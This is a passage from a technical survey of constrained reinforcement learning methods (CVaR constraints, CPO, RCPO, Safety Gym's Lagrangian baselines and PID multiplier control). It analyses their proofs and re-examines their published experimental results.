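The zero duality gap for ordinary CMDPs depends on mixing: if two policies meet a limit on average cost, tossing a coin between them at the start of each run meets it too. CVaR limits lack this property, so the linear-programming proof does not carry over to them. For example, if one policy costs 1 on every run and another costs 10 on 0.5% of runs and nothing otherwise, each has a CVaR of 1 at the 0.95 level. After a fair coin toss between them, the worst 5% of runs consist of 0.25 percentage points at 10 and 4.75 at 1, which gives a CVaR of 1.45.

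Memoryless policies may no longer be enough either. An agent that has already incurred a large cost on this run should perhaps act differently from one that has not, even in the same state. The penalty (Z − ν)⁺ also depends on the whole run, which is a problem for a critic, since a critic estimates what is still to come from the current state alone. Chow and colleagues solve both problems by adding a number u to the state. It starts at ν and changes after every step:

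u_{t+1} = (u_t − c_t)/γ.

The variable u is the cost a run can still incur before it enters the high-cost tail, rescaled to offset discounting. If the run ends at step T, then γ^T(−u_T)⁺ equals (Z − ν)⁺. Adding a single cost of λ(−u_T)⁺/(1 − α) at the end therefore reproduces the penalty after discounting. For fixed λ and ν, the enlarged problem is an ordinary MDP whose value function a critic can estimate.

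Chow and colleagues cite Bäuerle and Ott for the claim that some optimal policy for the constrained problem is deterministic and depends only on the time, the state and the accumulated cost. But the constrained problem does not always have a deterministic optimal policy. In a one-step version of the two-action example, a limit of 0.4 on the CVaR at level 0.5 allows choosing A with probability 0.2, but the only feasible deterministic choice is B. The error does not affect the algorithms, because they search over randomised policies.

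Their theorem for the version that learns from whole runs guarantees convergence, with probability one, to a locally optimal policy. *Policy Gradients for CVaR-Constrained MDPs* points out that finding the global optimum is intractable even for a variance constraint, so a global guarantee is unlikely.

The theorem for the CVaR actor-critic also assumes that the critic's error vanishes, which a fixed set of features rarely allows, and that the samples come from the discounted occupation measure, in which a visit at step t counts in proportion to γ^t. An agent that just runs its policy gives late steps full weight, although with γ = 0.95 step 20 should count only 36% as much as step 0. Ending the run after each step with probability 1 − γ and keeping only the last state and action gives correct samples but discards most of the data. Chow and Ghavamzadeh listed a proof for ordinary runs as future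 work in 2014, and it was still listed as future work in 2018. The chance-constrained actor-critic avoids this sampling problem because it does not discount.

### A limit met with too much room

In the main experiment, a buyer must purchase an item within 20 periods. The price doubles with probability 0.65 and otherwise halves, but it is capped at 5. Each period of waiting costs 0.1. The goal is to keep the mean cost low with a CVaR of at most 3 at the 0.95 level. In the chance-constrained variant, at most 5% of runs may cost 3 or more.

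| Method | Mean cost | VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | 1.177 | 4.005 | 4.464 |
| Policy gradient with CVaR limit | 1.997 | 2.000 | 2.000 |
| Plain actor-critic | 1.113 | 3.220 | 3.331 |
| Actor-critic with CVaR limit | 1.343 | 1.290 | 2.208 |
| Actor-critic with chance constraint | 1.817 | 2.300 | 4.006 |

All the constrained policies meet their limits. The last row also shows the weakness of chance constraints, because the average of the worst runs rose from 3.331 to 4.006 even though the value at risk fell from 3.220 to 2.300.

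The policy gradient method with the CVaR limit incurs a cost of almost exactly 2 on every run, although the limit is 3. At a true optimum, a constraint with that much slack would have no influence. Because the estimated CVaR is below the limit, the multiplier should fall to zero, leaving the actor to minimise mean cost alone. Plain policy gradient does just that and found a mean of 1.177, so the constrained policy, with a mean of 1.997, has probably stopped in a flat region far from the best policy. Chow and colleagues also attribute the slack to local optimality, and note the same slack in earlier experiments by Bhatnagar and Lakshmanan and by Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh. The actor-critic's result supports this explanation, since it meets the same limit with a mean of 1.343. Its policy also takes the accumulated cost as an input, but this adds no information here because the accumulated cost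 depends only on how long the buyer has waited, which is already part of the state.

One suggestion is to mix the cautious policy with the unconstrained one until the CVaR reaches its limit. This lowers the mean only a little. The mixture's CVaR is at least the weighted average of the two policies' CVaRs, so the unconstrained policy can have a weight of at most 41%, and the mean cannot fall below 1.66.

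None of the learned policies does as well as accepting the opening price at once. The published parameters set that price at 1, so a buyer who accepts it always pays 1, and the mean and CVaR are both 1. Either all the methods learned poor policies or the experiment used different parameters from the printed ones. The slack was smaller in the 2014 version, where the policy gradient reached a CVaR of 1.762 against a limit of 1.9 at the 0.9 level. Without the constraint, the CVaR was 2.086.

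The second experiment chose advertisements for simulated website visitors over 15 steps, using a simulator that Adobe had trained on real data. It aimed to maximise clicks while keeping the average for the worst 5% of users at 0.12 or more. Chow and colleagues report that the constrained policy gradient raised this average from 0.037 to 0.126, while mean clicks fell from 0.396 to 0.287. But 0.037 and 0.126 cannot be averages for the worst 5%. A click counts for at least 0.73 after discounting, so a mean of 0.287 implies that at most four in ten users ever clicked, and the worst 5% must have had no clicks. The numbers would fit an average over everyone except the best 5%, which is a much weaker form of protection.

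### Constrained Policy Optimization and its rival

All these policies used fixed features. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks instead and returned to a limit on average cost. They objected that primal-dual methods, including Chow and colleagues' algorithm, guarantee a feasible policy only at convergence. An industrial robot that could break things while learning needs a feasible policy at every update.

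Their method, CPO, extends TRPO, which improves a policy in steps that change its action probabilities only slightly. TRPO measures the change by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the old and new policies, averaged over states, and keeps it below a small number δ. The permitted area is the trust region. CPO adds the cost limit to this step. Let g and b be the gradients of J_R and J_C with respect to θ, and let H be the matrix that describes how fast the divergence grows in each direction. The change x in the parameters then solves

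maximise g·x subject to J_C(π) − d + b·x ≤ 0 and ½ x·Hx ≤ δ.

The solution is a step in the direction H⁻¹(g − λb). With a single constraint, λ has a closed-form solution, which CPO recomputes at every update. A line search then shortens the step if the estimated cost is still too high. If no step within the trust region can satisfy the limit, CPO takes a step that only reduces the cost.

Achiam and colleagues prove that the exact version of this update exceeds the limit by at most

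√(2δ) γ ε_C / (1 − γ)²,

where ε_C is the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy in any state, that is, how much more its next action costs in the long run than the old policy's would. Their experiments used δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.995, which makes the factor in front of ε_C about 5,600. Even an ε_C of 0.01 would permit an excess of 56, while the limits ranged from 0.1 to 10. The theorem thus says little about these experiments, and CPO's record in them has to stand on its own. For extra safety, in all but one environment they added the predicted probability of soon entering an unsafe state to the cost.

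For comparison they built a baseline called PDO, for primal-dual optimization. It steps in the same direction H⁻¹(g − λb), as far as the trust region and the line search allow, but it carries its multiplier over from one update to the next:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d)).

Achiam and colleagues gave PDO the same trust-region steps as CPO to make the comparison fair. This made PDO equivalent to TRPO applied to the reward r − λc with a learned multiplier, the method now called TRPO-Lagrangian. Later papers, such as *SB-TRPO* (2025), usually credit that method to OpenAI's 2019 work. PDO updates the multiplier as the earlier algorithms did, but it does not meet the conditions of their proofs, because the multiplier's step size η is constant and the trust region keeps the policy's step at a fixed length.

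Achiam and colleagues tested agents on two tasks. In Circle, the agent earns reward for running around a circle but must stay within a strip narrower than the circle. In Gather, it collects apples and must avoid bombs. A point mass and a four-legged "ant" did both tasks, and a simple humanoid did only Circle. They averaged results over 5 random seeds for the point mass and 10 for the ant and humanoid.

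CPO brought the cost close to the limit in every environment and held it there without giving up reward. PDO usually ended with a feasible policy, but its cost often over- or undershot the limit during training. In Ant-Circle, PDO's cost stayed near the limit until about iteration 350, when the ant learned to run and the cost spiked. The multiplier λ rose too slowly to correct this, since with η = 0.01 an excess cost of 10 raises it by only 0.1 per iteration.

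Starting with a high multiplier may prevent such spikes, but when Achiam and colleagues tried λ = 1,000 for the point mass, PDO stayed feasible and lost much of its reward. This was a harsh test, because the multiplier falls so slowly that the agent in effect trained under a huge fixed penalty. The multiplier falls fastest when the cost is zero, by ηd per iteration, which is 0.05 for Point-Circle, where the limit d is 5. At that rate, it would need 20,000 iterations, or a billion steps of experience, to fall from 1,000 to zero.

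They also ran TRPO with moderate fixed penalties. In Ant-Circle, the ant maximised its reward at an enormous constraint cost when the penalty was 1, but never learned to earn any reward when it was 5. This abrupt change resembles the switch from A to B in the two-action example. It could also come from exploration, because an untrained ant under a heavy penalty may learn to stand still before it discovers that running earns reward. An adaptive multiplier that starts at zero would help with exploration, since the ant can learn to run before the penalty grows.

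The comparison favours CPO, but the evidence is narrow. Achiam and colleagues tried only two values of η for PDO, 0.001 and 0.01, and reported the better one. They acknowledged that too small a value fails to enforce the limit and too large a value makes the agent overcautious, and they presented not having to choose η as an advantage of CPO. Two years later, Ray, Achiam and Amodei tested a larger set of tasks in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* and found that CPO did poorly compared with Lagrangian methods.

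## Reward Constrained Policy Optimization and the naming of the two baselines, 2018 to 2019

CPO and PDO limit a discounted sum of costs. An engineer who wants robot motors to last may prefer to limit the average torque over a run, but this is awkward for an actor-critic method if runs can end early. Suppose a walking robot uses 50% of its maximum torque for 10 steps. If it then falls, its average is 50%. If it walks another 90 steps at 20%, its average is 23%. The weight of the first 10 steps depends on the length of the run, so the average cannot be split into a cost already incurred and a cost still to come. Critics are trained with the Bellman equation, V(s) = E[c + γV(s')], which requires that split.

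Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, avoided the problem by measuring the cost in two ways. Their algorithm, RCPO, trains the actor and the critic on a penalised reward,

r̂(s, a) = r(s, a) − λc(s, a),

whose discounted total always has a Bellman equation. The multiplier responds to the original constraint, which the algorithm measures over complete runs:

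λ ← min(M, max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d))).

Here J_C(π) is the average torque, or another quantity the designer wants to limit. The discounted total of c, written J_Cγ(π) below, is used only to update the actor. The critic learns fastest, the actor more slowly and the multiplier slowest, as in Borkar's algorithm.

Borkar had already trained his critic on an altered reward, r − λ(c − d), and his long-run averages have their own Bellman equation because the run never ends. RCPO added a separation between the signal that guides the policy and the limit the policy must meet. This makes the method easy to adopt, since an existing actor-critic program needs only a different reward and a few lines to update λ.

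### What the separation costs

Any policy that RCPO converges to is locally optimal for J_R − λJ_Cγ, so ∇J_R = λ∇J_Cγ at that policy. A constrained optimum instead requires ∇J_R to be a multiple of ∇J_C. The two conditions agree only if the discounted cost and the original cost have gradients in the same direction. The envelope argument also fails, because J_C − d is no longer the slope, with respect to λ, of the function that the actor maximises. RCPO can therefore converge to a feasible policy that is not locally optimal for the constrained problem.

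The convergence theorem guarantees only feasibility. Tessler and colleagues assume that every local minimum of J_Cγ satisfies the original limit, and conclude that RCPO converges with probability one to a feasible policy. Their example of such a minimum is a robot that applies no torque, which minimises both measures of cost. While the policy breaks the limit, λ keeps rising, so the penalty eventually outweighs the reward. The actor's updates then reduce J_Cγ until the policy reaches a local minimum, which is feasible by assumption.

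For a neural network this assumption is very hard to check. With γ = 0.99, torque at step 500 counts for less than 1% of the same torque at the start, so what happens late in a run barely affects the policy updates. The proof also lets the cap M go to infinity, although the two-timescale theory it relies on requires λ to stay bounded. If the assumption fails, Tessler and colleagues suggest estimating the gradient of the original constraint from complete runs, which means doing without the critic.

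They also state that the solution of the relaxed problem approaches that of the constrained problem as λ increases. This is not true in general. In the two-action example, every λ above 1 produces the policy "always B", which satisfies the constraint but earns no reward.

### A rover and six robots

In the first experiment a rover crosses a grid to a goal, and the shorter routes pass more rocks. On each step it moves in a random direction with probability 0.05, and a crash ends the run. Tessler and colleagues limited the probability of a crash to 1% in one version and 50% in the other. RCPO learned faster and with less variance than a method that optimised the Lagrangian directly from complete runs.

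This shows the value of a critic more than the value of the separation. A crash probability is the expected total of a cost that equals 1 at the crash and 0 otherwise, so it already satisfies an undiscounted Bellman equation, and an ordinary critic could have estimated it.

The six robot tasks limited average torque to 25% of the maximum. Tessler and colleagues trained the robots with PPO, a simpler successor to TRPO that removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set ratio in one update. This was a PPO-Lagrangian method more than a year before OpenAI used the name. Each run lasted a million steps, and they compared the results with PPO under fixed multipliers of 0, 0.00001, 0.1 and 100. The table gives the final torque and reward for three of the five settings.

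| Robot | λ = 0 | λ = 0.1 | RCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4%, 94.4 | 32.8%, 16.5 | 24%, 72.7 |
| Walker2d | 24.6%, 3364.1 | 13.6%, 823.5 | 25.2%, 591.6 |
| Hopper | 31.5%, 2610.7 | 15.7%, 865.9 | 26%, 1138.5 |
| Humanoid | 28.6%, 617.1 | 28.5%, 1151.8 | 24.3%, 606.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 37.8%, 2989.5 | 13.87%, −0.4 | 26.7%, 1547.1 |
| Ant | 36.7%, 1313.1 | 16.6%, 1012.2 | 15.2%, 1031.5 |

The HalfCheetah results are the strongest evidence for an adaptive multiplier. A fixed penalty of 0.1 stopped the robot from earning any reward, while RCPO kept about half of the unconstrained reward. But the fixed values tested are far apart, and a value between 0.00001 and 0.1 might have worked as well.

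RCPO ended slightly above the limit on the Walker2d, Hopper and HalfCheetah robots. The multiplier λ may still have been rising when training stopped, since it started at zero with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. Without a penalty, HalfCheetah exceeded the limit by about 0.13. Even if λ were updated at each of the million steps, an excess of that size would raise it to only about 0.065.

RCPO's result on Walker2d is harder to justify. Plain PPO already met the limit there, so the right multiplier was zero, yet RCPO earned less than a fifth of plain PPO's reward. On Ant, RCPO stopped at 15.2%, far below the limit, and earned less than the unconstrained policy. Chow and colleagues' CVaR experiments had the same unexplained gap below the limit, and a poor local optimum is again the likely cause.

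### OpenAI's two baselines

On 21 November 2019 OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, together with the benchmark paper by Ray, Achiam and Amodei. Ray and colleagues define Lagrangian methods as gradient ascent on θ and descent on λ for the Lagrangian, and call the combinations of this approach with TRPO and PPO TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian. The definition includes little else, and does not specify how many critics to use or how to scale the objective.

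Later implementations mostly use two critics, one for reward and one for cost. With A_R and A_C for the advantages, meaning how much better or costlier an action is than the policy's average, the code in Safe Policy Optimization's *Lagrangian Methods* trains the policy on

(A_R − λA_C) / (1 + λ).

RCPO's single critic learns V_R − λV_C, which changes whenever λ does. If V_C is 20 and λ rises from 1 to 2, the critic's estimate is wrong by 20. Separate critics for V_R and V_C remain valid because neither depends on λ. Dividing the objective by 1 + λ keeps a large multiplier from causing huge policy updates. This matters for PPO but not for an exact TRPO step, whose length depends on the trust region and not on the scale of the objective.

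The benchmark has 18 constrained environments. In each, one of three robots (Point, Car or the four-legged Doggo) moves to a goal, presses buttons or pushes a box, at one of two levels of difficulty. Every step with an unsafe contact has a cost of 1, and the limit was 25 per run of 1,000 steps. The layout changes at the start of each run, so an agent can't memorise a safe route. Ray and colleagues trained with three random seeds per environment, for 10 million steps with Point and Car and 100 million with Doggo. They divided the return, the final excess over the cost limit and the cost per step over all of training by the corresponding values for unconstrained PPO.

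| Algorithm | Return | Excess cost | Cost during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

The Lagrangian methods almost eliminated the excess over the limit but lost most of the reward, while CPO kept most of the reward and reduced the excess by less than half. Ray and colleagues rank any agent that breaks the limit below every agent that meets it, so the Lagrangian methods clearly rank higher. Someone who could tolerate moderate violations might prefer CPO, which matched PPO's return on the Point tasks with about a third of PPO's excess.

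The averages also obscure a failure on Doggo, where the constrained agents were safe mainly because they accomplished almost nothing. PPO-Lagrangian's normalised return was 0.0 and TRPO-Lagrangian's was 0.054, although unconstrained PPO had learned to walk and score there.

### Why the 2017 result did not hold

CPO outperformed PDO in 2017, and OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) called the reversal of that result surprising. Ray and colleagues attribute the reversal to approximation errors in CPO and infer that their tasks are harder than those on which Achiam and colleagues tested CPO.

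Lagrangian methods also face approximation errors, so these errors alone do not explain why only CPO failed. A likely reason is that CPO calculates its multiplier from scratch at every update, using the current excess cost but not earlier excesses. If its estimates repeatedly overstate how much each update will reduce cost, the excess can persist. A learned multiplier keeps growing for as long as the excess lasts, whatever the cause.

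Tuning probably also contributed. Achiam and colleagues tried only two step sizes for PDO. Ray and colleagues tuned each class of algorithm by hand and warned against reading the results as the best each could do. Favouritism towards the Lagrangian methods is an unlikely explanation, since Achiam co-wrote both papers.

The 2019 version of CPO also lacked the failure predictor that had added a safety margin to the cost in most of the 2017 experiments. Violations must have been more likely without it, but its absence probably does not explain the whole gap. On Doggo, CPO's excess was 1.065 times that of unconstrained PPO, which is a lot for a safety margin to correct. Ray and colleagues did not test these explanations separately.

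The reversal does not hold in every comparison either. On a car navigation task in *Saute RL* (2022), the mean safety cost during training was 16.75 for CPO, 16.65 for TRPO-Lagrangian and 19.88 without a constraint.

### Which links of descent are documented

In the RCPO paper, Tessler and colleagues cite work by Borkar and by Bhatnagar and Lakshmanan for the use of Lagrange multipliers, and say their main proof is similar in essence to Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh's. They also cite CPO and propose combining it with RCPO.

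In the paper presenting OpenAI's baselines, Ray and colleagues cite Altman's book, the preprint of Chow and colleagues' risk-constrained algorithms, and CPO. They cite neither Borkar nor RCPO, although RCPO had been public for 18 months. Their paper cites a 2019 paper by Bohez and colleagues on value-constrained control as evidence that constrained learning works for complex robots, not as the origin of the multiplier update. It defines the Lagrangian methods without a citation.

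PDO is the best-supported ancestor of the two baselines, because Achiam had built it as a baseline two years earlier and TRPO-Lagrangian repeats its design. PPO-Lagrangian replaces TRPO with PPO. *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Achiam, 2021) gives a consistent account, in which CPO came first, Safety Gym exposed its limits, and work on the Lagrangian baseline followed. Ray and colleagues may have read RCPO without citing it, but the multiplier update is a textbook method, and two groups could easily have attached it to PPO independently. A documented link exists by 2020, when Achiam co-authored a paper that cited RCPO and compared its single critic with separate ones.

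### The multiplier as an integral controller

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) treats the multiplier λ as a controller, like a thermostat that adjusts the heating to hold a temperature. The classic update adds up all past deviations from the limit, which engineers call integral control. This controller responds late because λ keeps rising while the cost is above the limit. λ is therefore at its highest when the cost returns to the limit, and it pushes the cost too far down.

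The two-action example shows this in three lines. Let the agent play A with probability p and follow the gradient of the Lagrangian, which is 1 − λ, and let time be continuous:

p' = 1 − λ and λ' = α(p − 0.4), hence p'' = −α(p − 0.4).

This is the equation of a spring without friction, so p swings around 0.4 for ever, and λ lags a quarter of a cycle behind. Stooke and colleagues observed the same lag in a simulated Doggo. Now add K_P(p − 0.4) to the multiplier, so that it also responds directly to the current excess. The equation becomes

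p'' = −α(p − 0.4) − K_P p',

and the new term acts as friction. The swings die out, and the resting point is still p = 0.4.

The full rule also reacts to increases in cost. With Δ for the current excess J_C − d, I for the running sum of excesses (never below zero) and ∂ for the latest rise in cost (zero if the cost fell), it sets

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂).

These are the proportional, integral and derivative terms of a PID controller. With K_P = K_D = 0, the rule reduces to the classic update.

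Stooke and colleagues tested PID control with PPO on four Safety Gym tasks, averaging four runs per setting. The classic update overshot or oscillated in most environments. A higher K_I removed the oscillations, but λ then swung between extremes and the return fell. Adding the proportional term reduced violations for every K_I below 0.1 and kept returns high over most of that range. The derivative term prevented overshoot. But the cost limits on the two Doggo tasks were 50 and 200, so the better returns there don't show that PID control solves the tasks on which the 2019 baselines failed at a limit of 25.

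Stooke and colleagues also qualified Tessler and colleagues' claim that RCPO is invariant to the scale of the reward. Scaling the reward doesn't change the optimal policy under the constraint. But if all rewards are 10 times larger, the best multiplier is also 10 times larger, and an unchanged learning rate takes longer to reach it. Stooke and colleagues corrected for this by scaling the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient. Learning curves on a Point task then stayed nearly identical when rewards varied by a factor of 100.

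### How the baselines perform now

Independent tests of PID control have been less favourable. *Saute RL* found no significant difference between PID-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian, even after considerable tuning, and none of the Lagrangian algorithms converged on a robot arm task.

*Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) compared PPO-Lagrangian with a PID version and with the best fixed multiplier from a sweep of 25 values. The comparison used eight tasks, two cost limits per task and 10 seeds, and none of the methods consistently performed best. By the paper's figures, PPO-Lagrangian's average cost was within the limit in 12 of the 16 cases and exceeded it by at most 11% in the other four. The PID version and the fixed multiplier each met the limit in 9 cases.

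Spoor and colleagues' test of PID control was weak. They set K_P and K_I both to 0.0001 and K_D to zero. With equal gains, the proportional term only counts the newest excess twice, which adds very little damping. They acknowledge that they tried only one configuration, which they call the most common in practice.

The fixed multipliers often missed their target by a wide margin. On a task that rewards circling, the multiplier chosen for a cost limit of 25 produced an average cost of 4.75. Spoor and colleagues attribute such misses to smoothing their curves, though an abrupt switch between two kinds of policy, like the one from A to B, would look much the same.

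PPO-Lagrangian's cost also varies widely between seeds. On the circling task at a limit of 25, its average cost was 19.94 with a standard deviation of 7.73, so some individual runs probably broke the limit. Spoor and colleagues raise the possibility of training with a stricter limit than the one required, but this can greatly reduce the return. On a button-pressing task, PPO-Lagrangian's return was 5.59 at a limit of 25 and 0.47 at a limit of 10. They did not test TRPO-Lagrangian, so their results don't show whether it still has the small lead over PPO-Lagrangian that it had in 2019.
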